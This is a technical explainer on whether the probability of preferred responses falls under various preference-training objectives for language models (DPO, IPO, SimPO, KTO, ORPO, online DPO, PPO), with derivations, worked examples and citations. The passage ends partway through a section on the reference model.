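# Does the probability of preferred responses fall under every preference-training objective? DPO, IPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO, online DPO and PPO compared

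## The falling probability and the objectives to be compared

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or another model pick the better answer in each pair, and then train the model to favour it. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the reinforcement learning with a single loss function, DPO, which developers compute directly on the pairs. Variants followed, including IPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO and online DPO. Developers use all these methods to make good answers more likely, but under DPO the better answer in a training pair often becomes less likely. The loss still goes down because the worse answer loses probability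 faster. Researchers have only partly settled whether the other objectives also lower the better answer's probability.

The probability of a preferred response can fall even when DPO trains on a single prompt. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement and asked for agreement or disagreement in one token (a word or a piece of one). They first trained the model to give the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt, with "No" as the better answer and "Never" as the worse. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at the lowest point of training. DPO's loss on a single pair can fall only if the probability of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", so the probability of "Never" must have shrunk by an even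 larger factor. The tokens that gained probability included several spellings of "Yes".

### Log-probability, margin and reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms:

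$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $|y|$ for the number of tokens. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, which is why some papers report the average per token instead. The same change can look quite different on the two scales. If the log-probability of that response drops by 10, the whole response becomes about 22,000 times less probable, while the average token becomes only about 5% less probable.

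A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. Papers also call the two chosen and rejected, or winner and loser. The margin is the difference of their log-probabilities,

$$M = \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x).$$

Suppose the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses start at −100 and −105 and end at −110 and −130. The margin has grown from 5 to 20, but both responses have become less probable.

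Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses and there is no comparison. A frozen copy of the resulting model often serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which the later training measures change. The usual measure of distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write as

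$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the models agree. It is an average over responses that the trained model produces, so a response that the model almost never produces contributes almost nothing. A preferred response from a dataset that the model didn't generate may be one of these, in which case its probability can fall a lot with little effect on the KL divergence.

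### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues gave the fall a name and a definition. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training pairs, and suppose that training has lowered the preference loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x).$$

Displacement means that the mean log-probability of the preferred responses is lower after training than before. Applying the same inequality to a single pair shows whether that pair's preferred response fell in probability. Because the definition uses a mean, a dataset can show displacement even though many of its preferred responses became more likely. The definition also uses the summed log-probability, so long responses, whose sums can change a lot, weigh more than they would in a per-token average.

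Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the pair loses, other responses gain. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. A benign fall can be larger than a catastrophic one. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, a bigger drop than in the "No" and "Never" case, but the tokens that gained notably were lower-case "yes" and versions with a leading space. Training the same model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" less, from 0.98 to 0.39, but "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that rose. They also found catastrophic displacement in full-length answers when they trained a model to refuse unsafe prompts.

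When responses are single tokens, researchers can list which tokens gained probability. Responses of several hundred tokens have too many alternatives to list, so researchers have to sample from the model and judge the outputs. This may be part of the reason why the practical importance of the fall is still in doubt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the fall preference displacement and counts it among the core issues of DPO, but adds that its exact impact in practice is not well known.

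### The objectives

The formulas below give the loss for one prompt, and training averages this loss over many prompts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

RLHF with PPO comes first historically, and DPO grew out of it. Developers train a separate reward model $r$ on the preference pairs, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, so that it gives better responses higher scores. This rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their scores. The language model then writes its own responses, and the algorithm looks for the model that solves

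$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

a high average reward less a charge for moving away from the reference model, with $\beta$ setting the price. PPO is the procedure for climbing this objective. It estimates for each token an advantage, the surplus benefit of producing that token at that point, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. It also clips the ratio between the new and the previous probability, which removes the incentive for large jumps in one step.

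Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the maximisation has an exact solution on paper. The best model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this equation gives the reward of a response in terms of the two models: $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the best one, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The constant is hopeless to compute, as it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss yields DPO:

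$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

In terms of margins, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(M - M_{\text{ref}}))$, where $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's margin on the pair. The reference model contributes one fixed number per pair. The loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

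Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes that last property. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replaced the logarithm of the sigmoid with a squared distance from a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(M - M_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The loss now penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short of it, and a larger $\tau$ holds the model closer to the reference. The motivating example for IPO has only two possible answers, one of which always wins, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. DPO drives the winner's probability to 1 at any regularisation strength, while IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.62 for $\tau = 1$. The preferred answer's probability can fall while its margin grows only if there is a third response, because with two answers any probability it loses goes to the other. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*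 (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) writes the IPO loss differently, multiplying the margins by $\beta$ and setting the target at 1. This is the same loss up to a constant factor if $\beta = 2\tau$.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that the reference costs memory and that it plays no part when the finished model generates text. In their runs, DPO left only about half of the training pairs with a higher average log-probability for the preferred response than for the dispreferred one. Their loss compares those averages directly:

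$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, but a softer one than IPO's, because the loss keeps falling after the model passes it. DPO, IPO and SimPO are all margin losses, meaning that each depends on the two responses only through the difference between their log-probabilities (per token, for SimPO). Adding the same amount to both terms of that difference doesn't change the loss.

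Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a proposal by Hong and colleagues from 2024, also does without a reference model, but it is not a margin loss. Write $\bar p(y)$ for the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which is a typical token probability for the response. In the form that Meng and colleagues print,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y^+)}{1-\bar p(y^+)} - \log\frac{\bar p(y^-)}{1-\bar p(y^-)}\right).$$

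The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss therefore depends on the probability of the preferred response itself, as well as on how the two responses compare.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who modelled how people perceive gains and losses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted a method that needs no pairs, only single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable. With $r_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as the change in log-probability since the reference, the loss is

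$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\pi - z_0))\right] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\pi))\right] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

Each response stands alone against a baseline $z_0$, which represents the KL divergence between the model and its reference; in practice the training code estimates it from prompts and responses deliberately mismatched within a batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ say how much each kind of response counts. When the data do come as pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. (The comparison table in *SimPO* gives the undesirable term the opposite sign, apparently a misprint, since minimising it would make bad responses more likely.)

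Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and changes only the source of the pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{online}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta(M - M_{\text{ref}})\right), \qquad y^+, y^- \text{ sampled from the current } \pi$$

During training the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge says which is better, and the update uses that fresh pair.

### Offline, on-policy and online

In describing where responses come from, papers do not clearly separate who wrote them from when they were written. Offline data are pairs fixed before training starts, whoever wrote them. On-policy pairs come from the model that is about to be trained. In online training, the model keeps producing new responses and a judge keeps scoring them as training runs.

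Pairs can therefore be both on-policy and offline. For example, DPO's original recipe was to sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, have people label them, and train on the fixed set. Rafailov and colleagues added that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that generated a dataset's responses is unavailable, they first fit the reference model to the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

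Meng and colleagues used both arrangements. For the Base setup, they trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by various other models. For the Instruct setup, they took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, had the starting model write five responses to each, scored these with a small ranking model, and kept the best and the worst as a pair. They did this in a single pass and describe the result as closer to on-policy. It is not fully on-policy because, after the first few updates, the model in training differs slightly from the one that wrote the pairs. Iterative DPO falls between this and fully online training. It alternates between sampling a new batch of pairs from the latest model and running DPO on them.

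Other authors use the terms more loosely. Raheja and Pochhi treat online and on-policy as synonyms. Lambert applies "on-policy" to preference data that mixes responses from the model in training with responses from a pool of other models. Even a method called PPO may not involve sampling. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested what they call offline PPO, which trains on a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one, though they concede that the name is somewhat imprecise.

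The table lists each objective in its usual form. The three columns after the name give its data, its reference model and the form of its loss, which are the candidate explanations for the fall in probability.

| Objective | Where the responses come from | Reference model | How the two responses enter the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs, from other writers or sampled once from the starting model | Yes | Through the margin, with no upper target |
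| IPO | As for DPO | Yes | Through the margin, with a fixed target |
| SimPO | As for DPO | No | Through the difference of per-token averages |
| ORPO | As for DPO | No | Through the difference of log-odds, plus an SFT term for the preferred response |
| KTO | Fixed single responses, or pairs split in two | Yes | Separately, each against a shared baseline |
| Online DPO | New pairs from the current model | Yes | As for DPO |
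| PPO | New responses from the current model; fixed pairs train only the reward model | Yes, in the KL penalty | Only through the reward model |

Few pairs of rows differ in only one column. DPO and online DPO differ only in their data, so comparing them isolates its effect, provided the judge and the prompts stay the same. DPO and IPO differ only in the shape of the loss. SimPO removes the reference model, but it also divides by length and adds $\gamma$, so a difference between SimPO and DPO has three possible sources. ORPO removes the reference model and also adds supervised fine-tuning. PPO differs from DPO in so many ways that comparing only those two does little to show which change mattered. Training settings also differ. For models of about 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate for KTO that is ten times the usual one for DPO.

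Measuring likelihood displacement is also a problem for online DPO and PPO, because the definition assumes a fixed set of pairs and their updates don't use one. A researcher can track the probability of preferred responses from an outside dataset while the model trains on its own samples, or check whether an update raises the probability of a response that the model has just written and the judge liked. These measurements can disagree, because a model may make its own good answers more likely while making another writer's good answers less likely.

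## Theory of the loss: when a gradient step lowers the preferred response

Simple algebra gives the approximate effect of each small update in preference training on the probability of each response in a pair. The effect depends on how strongly the loss pushes on each response, and on how much making one response more likely also makes the other more likely. For a given model and pair, DPO, IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO differ only in the strength of those pushes, so the same algebra gives a prediction for each.

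### One step on one pair

Gradient descent moves the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On a single pair, each of the five losses depends on the parameters only through two numbers, the log-probabilities of the responses. Call them $z_w$ and $z_l$, for winner and loser. (KTO's baseline $z_0$ also depends on the model, but the training code treats it as a constant when it computes gradients.) Each log-probability has its own gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$:

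$$s_w = \nabla_\theta z_w, \qquad s_l = \nabla_\theta z_l$$

The vector $s_w$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the preferred response fastest, and its length $|s_w|$ measures how sensitive that response is to a change in the parameters. By the chain rule, a step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(d_w s_w - d_l s_l), \qquad d_w = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w}, \quad d_l = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}.$$

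The update weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ are ordinary numbers. They set the strength of the upward push on the preferred response and of the downward push on the dispreferred one. When the step is small, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$, so

$$\Delta z_w \approx \eta\left(d_w |s_w|^2 - d_l\, s_w \!\cdot\! s_l\right)$$

$$\Delta z_l \approx \eta\left(d_w\, s_w \!\cdot\! s_l - d_l |s_l|^2\right).$$

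The term $d_w|s_w|^2$ is the intended push on the preferred response. The term $d_l\, s_w \cdot s_l$ is a side effect of pushing the other response down. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product (the gradient overlap) is positive, and the side effect works against the intended push. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived these equations in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) and named the effect gradient entanglement. Chen, Wu and colleagues obtained the same equations in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) for a wider family of losses, including some with separate terms for the two responses.

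Under DPO the two weights are equal. If $d$ is their common value, subtracting the second equation from the first gives a change in the margin of $\eta d\,|s_w - s_l|^2$. A squared length can't be negative, so to first order a DPO step never shrinks the margin. The probability of the preferred response can still rise or fall, and the loss doesn't favour either outcome.

### When the responses rise, fall or part

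Suppose both weights are positive, as they are in ordinary training. Rearranging the two equations gives what Yuan and colleagues call the gradient condition. The preferred response rises if

$$s_w \!\cdot\! s_l < \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,|s_w|^2,$$

and the dispreferred response falls if

$$s_w \!\cdot\! s_l < \frac{d_l}{d_w}\,|s_l|^2.$$

When the overlap is zero or negative, both inequalities hold, so the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. A positive overlap can violate either inequality but not both. The two probabilities may then rise together or fall together, but the preferred response's probability never falls while the other's rises.

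For DPO the ratio of the weights is 1, and the probabilities of both responses fall when the inner product of their gradients lies between $|s_w|^2$ and $|s_l|^2$. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so this can only happen if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that it often does.

Chen and colleagues put the condition in terms of the ratio. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For positive $\rho$, the responses part if

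$$\rho\,\frac{|s_l|}{|s_w|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{|s_l|}{|s_w|}.$$

This range is called the disentanglement band. The probabilities of both responses fall when the ratio is below the band and rise when it is above. The model and the response pair determine where the band lies, while the loss determines the ratio. The band's upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times its lower edge, a factor of 1.56 when the cosine $\rho$ between the gradients is 0.8 but only 1.11 when it is 0.95. When the gradients are nearly parallel, a loss would therefore need very precisely tuned weights to raise the preferred response's probability while lowering the other's.

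For a pair with $|s_w| = 2$, $|s_l| = 3$ and a cosine of 0.8, the overlap is $2 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$ and the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. Three ratios give the following changes, in units of $\eta d_l$.

| Ratio $d_w/d_l$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 | 4.8 − 9 = −4.2 | +3.4 |
| 1.5 | 6 − 4.8 = +1.2 | 7.2 − 9 = −1.8 | +3.0 |
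| 2 | 8 − 4.8 = +3.2 | 9.6 − 9 = +0.6 | +2.6 |

The margin grows in every row, so a researcher who tracked only the margin would judge all three runs successful. DPO's ratio of 1 lies below the band here because of this pair's gradient lengths and cosine. Swapping the two lengths, so that the preferred response has the longer gradient, moves the band to between 0.53 and 0.83. DPO's ratio is then above the band, and DPO raises the preferred response by 4.2 and the dispreferred one by 0.8. Keeping the original lengths but lowering the cosine to 0.5 widens the band to between 0.75 and 3, so DPO raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one.

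On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the band is $|s_l|/|s_w|$, or 1.5 in the example. A training procedure can reach it without a new loss. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting, which puts the ratio at this midpoint when the original weights are equal. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration rescales the two gradients to put the ratio there without changing the value of the loss.

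### Where the overlap comes from

Two answers to the same prompt usually share words, which is a large part of why a gradient step can lower the preferred response's probability. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs that differ in a single token in the middle, such as two sentences that are identical except for "positive" and "negative". In their simplified model, a change to the token scores after one response's opening words carries over in full to the scores after the other's. To first order, a DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged and raises that of the preferred token. The tokens after the difference are the same in both responses, so the loss pushes each of them up after one opening and down after the other.

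A case with only two possible tokens shows how that can lower the probability of the preferred response. Suppose the model gives the shared next token a probability of 0.9 after the preferred opening and 0.7 after the dispreferred one. If the shared token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the two token scores is $(1-p, -(1-p))$, which is $(0.1, -0.1)$ in the preferred response and $(0.3, -0.3)$ in the dispreferred one. The gradients are parallel, but the second is three times as long, so a DPO step lowers the shared token's log-probability by 0.04 in the preferred response and 0.12 in the dispreferred one, times the step size and the common weight. Each further shared token can add another such loss, and in a long response the sum can outweigh the gain at the one token where the responses differ.

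Yuan and colleagues assume, following earlier work on DPO, that the shared token is more probable after the preferred opening. If it were more probable after the dispreferred opening, the gradient lengths would swap and both log-probabilities would rise instead of falling.

The theory looks more favourable to DPO when answers are one token long. If training changes only the model's last layer, the matrix that turns its internal state into a score for each token, DPO raises the preferred token's probability. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model that spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens, but the even spread isn't needed. The preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to $1 - p_w + p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the two tokens, and this is never negative.

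The proof covers only a frozen internal state, so it doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues' run with "No" and "Never", where the preferred token's probability fell. When training also changes the internal state, each token's gradient has a further part, which depends on the token's row in the last-layer matrix minus the probability-weighted average row. These parts can overlap strongly for two tokens with similar meanings. The amount of overlap therefore depends on which parameters are trained, as well as on the text of the responses.

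### The weights of each objective

Chen and colleagues tabulate the weights for DPO, IPO, SimPO and a simplified KTO that omits $\beta$ and the baseline. The table below restores both and adds ORPO and a second version of IPO. Here $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and dispreferred responses, and $u = M - M_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin gained over the reference model. $\bar M$ is the difference between the two responses' per-token average log-probabilities, and $\bar u$ is the gain in $\bar M$ over the reference model. For KTO, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities from the reference model, and $\sigma'(a) = \sigma(a)(1 - \sigma(a))$ is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at zero.

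| Objective | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$ | the same | 1 |
| IPO, as published | $2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - u\right)$ | the same | 1 |
| IPO, per-token version | $\frac{2}{n_w}\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - \bar u\right)$ | $\frac{2}{n_l}\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - \bar u\right)$ | $n_l/n_w$ |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{n_w}\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta \bar M)$ | $\frac{\beta}{n_l}\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta \bar M)$ | $n_l/n_w$ |
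| KTO | $\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(r_w - z_0))$ | $\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(r_l - z_0))$ | changes during training |
| ORPO | $\frac{1}{n_w}\left(1 + \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-\bar p_w}\right)$ | $\frac{1}{n_l}\cdot\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-\bar p_l}$ | above 1 for similar responses |

At the first step of training, DPO, both versions of IPO, SimPO and KTO all have a ratio of exactly 1 if the responses are equally long and KTO uses its default constants. Their steps differ in size but have the same direction, so if DPO's first step lowers the probability of a pair's preferred response, the others' first steps do too. Only ORPO starts differently. IPO, SimPO and KTO can diverge from DPO later in training, or on pairs of unequal length.

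**IPO.** As published, IPO weights the two responses in the same ratio as DPO throughout training, and on any given pair it moves the preferred response in the same direction as DPO until the margin reaches its target. At the target both weights are zero, and beyond it they turn negative, which reverses the step. In the worked example, an IPO step beyond the target would raise the preferred response by 0.8 and the dispreferred one by 4.2, in units of the weight's size. IPO should therefore show the same kind of fall as DPO, but the fall should stop at the target, whereas DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows but never reach zero. If the gradients kept their values from the example, the preferred response would lose 0.8 for every 3.4 gained in margin. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is a gain of 5, so the preferred response would have lost about 1.2 by the time IPO reached it.

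Yuan and colleagues note that TRL, a widely used training library, divides the log-probabilities in the IPO loss by the number of tokens, and that the inventors of IPO later said this improves performance. In this per-token version, the ratio is $n_l/n_w$, as in SimPO, and the target is much further away. For two responses of 200 tokens and the same $\tau = 0.1$, the target gain of 5 per token is a gain of 1,000 in the summed margin, so the stopping point may be too far off to matter unless the user raises $\tau$ to compensate. Readers need to know which version produced a training curve labelled "IPO" before they can compare it with the theory.

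**SimPO.** The ratio is the length of the dispreferred response divided by the length of the preferred one, so it is 2 when the dispreferred response is twice as long. The band also changes with length, because the gradient of a longer response is a sum over more tokens. SimPO therefore does not always raise the probability of the preferred response when it is the shorter one.

Whether SimPO's or DPO's ratio falls within the band depends on how fast gradient norms grow with response length. If $|s_w|$ and $|s_l|$ were proportional to the number of tokens, the middle of the band would be at $n_l/n_w$, which is SimPO's ratio for every pair. If the token gradients were closer to independent, the norms would grow roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. With a cosine of 0.8 and a dispreferred response twice as long as the preferred one, the band would then run from 1.13 to 1.77. SimPO's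 ratio of 2 would raise the probability of both responses, and DPO's ratio of 1 would lower both. If the preferred response were twice as long instead, SimPO would lower both and DPO would raise both.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that SimPO is more likely than DPO to separate the responses when their lengths differ greatly, which fits the case of proportional growth. SimPO has no such advantage for pairs of similar length. Its ratio is still about 1 even though it has no reference model, so removing the reference doesn't by itself prevent the preferred response's probability from falling.

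**KTO.** Chen and colleagues class KTO as a disentangled objective because its weights come from two separate terms. The gradients still overlap, so whether a step raises or lowers the preferred response's probability depends on the ratio of the weights. At the start of training, both responses have the same log-probability as under the reference and the baseline is zero, so the ratio is $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both constants to 1 by default and recommend a ratio between 1 and 1.5 for data with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. In the worked example the band begins at 1.2, so recommended ratios below 1.2 lower the preferred response's probability and those above 1.2 raise it.

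After that the ratio depends on how far each response has moved. If $\beta = 0.1$, the baseline is still zero, the preferred response has lost 5 and the dispreferred one has lost 25, the bell curve gives 0.235 for the first and 0.070 for the second. The ratio is about 3.4, so KTO now pushes down less on the dispreferred response and would raise both responses in the example. But if the preferred response has lost 40 and the dispreferred one only 10, the ratio is 0.09, and KTO barely pushes the preferred response back up. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's influence vanishes as its change from the reference becomes extreme in either direction. They see this as a benefit because such an example may be mislabelled, but it is a drawback when a correctly labelled response has already collapsed. Yuan and colleagues draw no general conclusion about KTO, which seems right to me only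 in the sense that the formula doesn't give one, since whether a step raises or lowers the preferred response depends on the constants and on the history of each response.

### ORPO and its supervised term

ORPO's weights take a little more work. Let $a = \log \bar p_w$ and $b = \log \bar p_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token. The log-odds of the preferred response are

$$g(a) = a - \log(1 - e^a), \qquad g'(a) = \frac{1}{1 - \bar p_w},$$

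and the loss is $-a - \lambda \log \sigma(g(a) - g(b))$. Differentiating gives

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = 1 + \frac{\lambda\delta}{1 - \bar p_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \frac{\lambda\delta}{1 - \bar p_l}, \qquad \delta = \sigma(g(b) - g(a)).$$

The number $\delta$ is one half when the two responses have equal odds and approaches zero as the preferred one pulls ahead. Since $a = z_w/n_w$ and $b = z_l/n_l$, dividing by the token counts gives the weights in the table, and their ratio is

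$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{n_l}{n_w}\left(\frac{1 - \bar p_l}{\lambda\delta} + \frac{1 - \bar p_l}{1 - \bar p_w}\right).$$

The fraction with $\lambda\delta$ in the denominator comes from the supervised term. It is large because Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, used small values of $\lambda$: 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for Phi-2. For responses of equal length with a typical token probability of one half, the ratio is 11 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 5 at $\lambda = 0.25$. At $\lambda = 1$, which they used to show how the log-probabilities move, the ratio is still 2.

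All three values lie above the band in the worked example, so ORPO would raise both responses. At a ratio of 11, the preferred response gains 39.2 and the dispreferred one 43.8, again times $\eta d_l$. The margin shrinks, as it does in this example whenever the ratio exceeds 5.25. A DPO step can't shrink the margin to first order. Supervised fine-tuning alone is the extreme case, where $d_l = 0$ and the dispreferred response changes by $\eta d_w$ times the overlap. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the preferred responses of a public preference dataset, the dispreferred ones rose as well, which is consistent with a mostly positive overlap.

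The prediction is most reliable early in training. ORPO skips the separate fine-tuning stage, so at first the model has had little training on the preferred responses and $|s_w|$ is likely to be large. As the model learns them, $|s_w|$ shrinks and the band moves up. If $|s_w|$ fell from 2 to 0.3 in the example while the other gradient and the cosine stayed the same, the band would run from 8 to 12.5, and a ratio of 11 would separate the responses.

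The odds themselves have a smaller effect. The factor $1/(1 - \bar p)$ grows with a response's probability, from 1.1 at a probability of 0.1 to 10 at 0.9, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the probability is low. It therefore amplifies the gradient more for the response the model already finds more probable, which helps the preferred response only if the model already ranks the pair correctly.

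### Batches, step size and the optimiser

Real training uses many pairs at once, and each pair's update also changes the responses of the others. For the preferred response of pair $i$, the change from a batch is proportional to

$$\sum_j \left(d_{w,j}\; s_{w,i} \!\cdot\! s_{w,j} - d_{l,j}\; s_{w,i} \!\cdot\! s_{l,j}\right),$$

and the single-pair calculation keeps only the term with $j = i$. If many preferred responses have a common style, they may lift one another. Likelihood displacement is a mean over the dataset, so these cross terms could settle its sign even if every pair, taken alone, pointed the other way.

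The step also has to be small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Yuan and colleagues found a case where the condition predicted the wrong result. They used DPO to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements, with pairs such as "Positive sentiment." and "Negative sentiment." The measured gradients satisfied the condition for the preferred response's probability to rise, but it fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, though interference between pairs could also explain the fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that when the learning rate is too high in KTO, desirable and undesirable responses both lose probability relative to the reference, which also points to step size.

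Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update by its recent gradients and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Rescaling changes the inner products, so two gradients can overlap more or less under AdamW than under plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW but calculated the band from unscaled gradients, and to save time they used only those of the output layer or the last trainable adapter layers. On Mistral-7B, this gave a similar band to using all the trained parameters. They present the equations as a way to derive sign conditions and don't claim to predict exact training curves.

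Their reward calibration is still a useful test because it changes the weights while keeping the data, the reference model and the form of the loss fixed. On models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, it more often kept the preferred response's probability from falling while the dispreferred response's probability fell. The ratio of the weights therefore appears to affect the outcome in real training, even where the one-step formula is too crude to predict it.

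## Theory of the reference model and the starting point

DPO, IPO and KTO measure a response's probability against a frozen reference model. The RLHF objective behind DPO penalizes the trained model for drifting from this reference. In DPO and IPO, however, the reference enters the loss only as one fixed number per pair, so it can't by itself stop the preferred response from losing much probability.

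### A constant inside the margin

A DPO step on one pair is $\eta\, d\,(s_w - s_l)$, with the common weight $d = \beta\,\sigma(\beta(M_{\text{ref}} - M))$. The gradients $s_w$ and $s_l$ come from the model in training, and the reference appears only in $d$, so a different reference would change the step's length but not its direction. In IPO the reference also determines where the weight reaches zero and changes sign. Neither loss penalizes an equal fall in both log-probabilities, because such a fall leaves the margin $M$ unchanged.

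Razin and colleagues write a family of losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, as functions of the margin, and put any reference model inside the function. SLiC stops at a target margin and, in their notation, has no reference model. Their formula for how fast the preferred response's log-probability changes is the same for all these losses, up to a factor that is positive as long as increasing the margin still lowers the loss.

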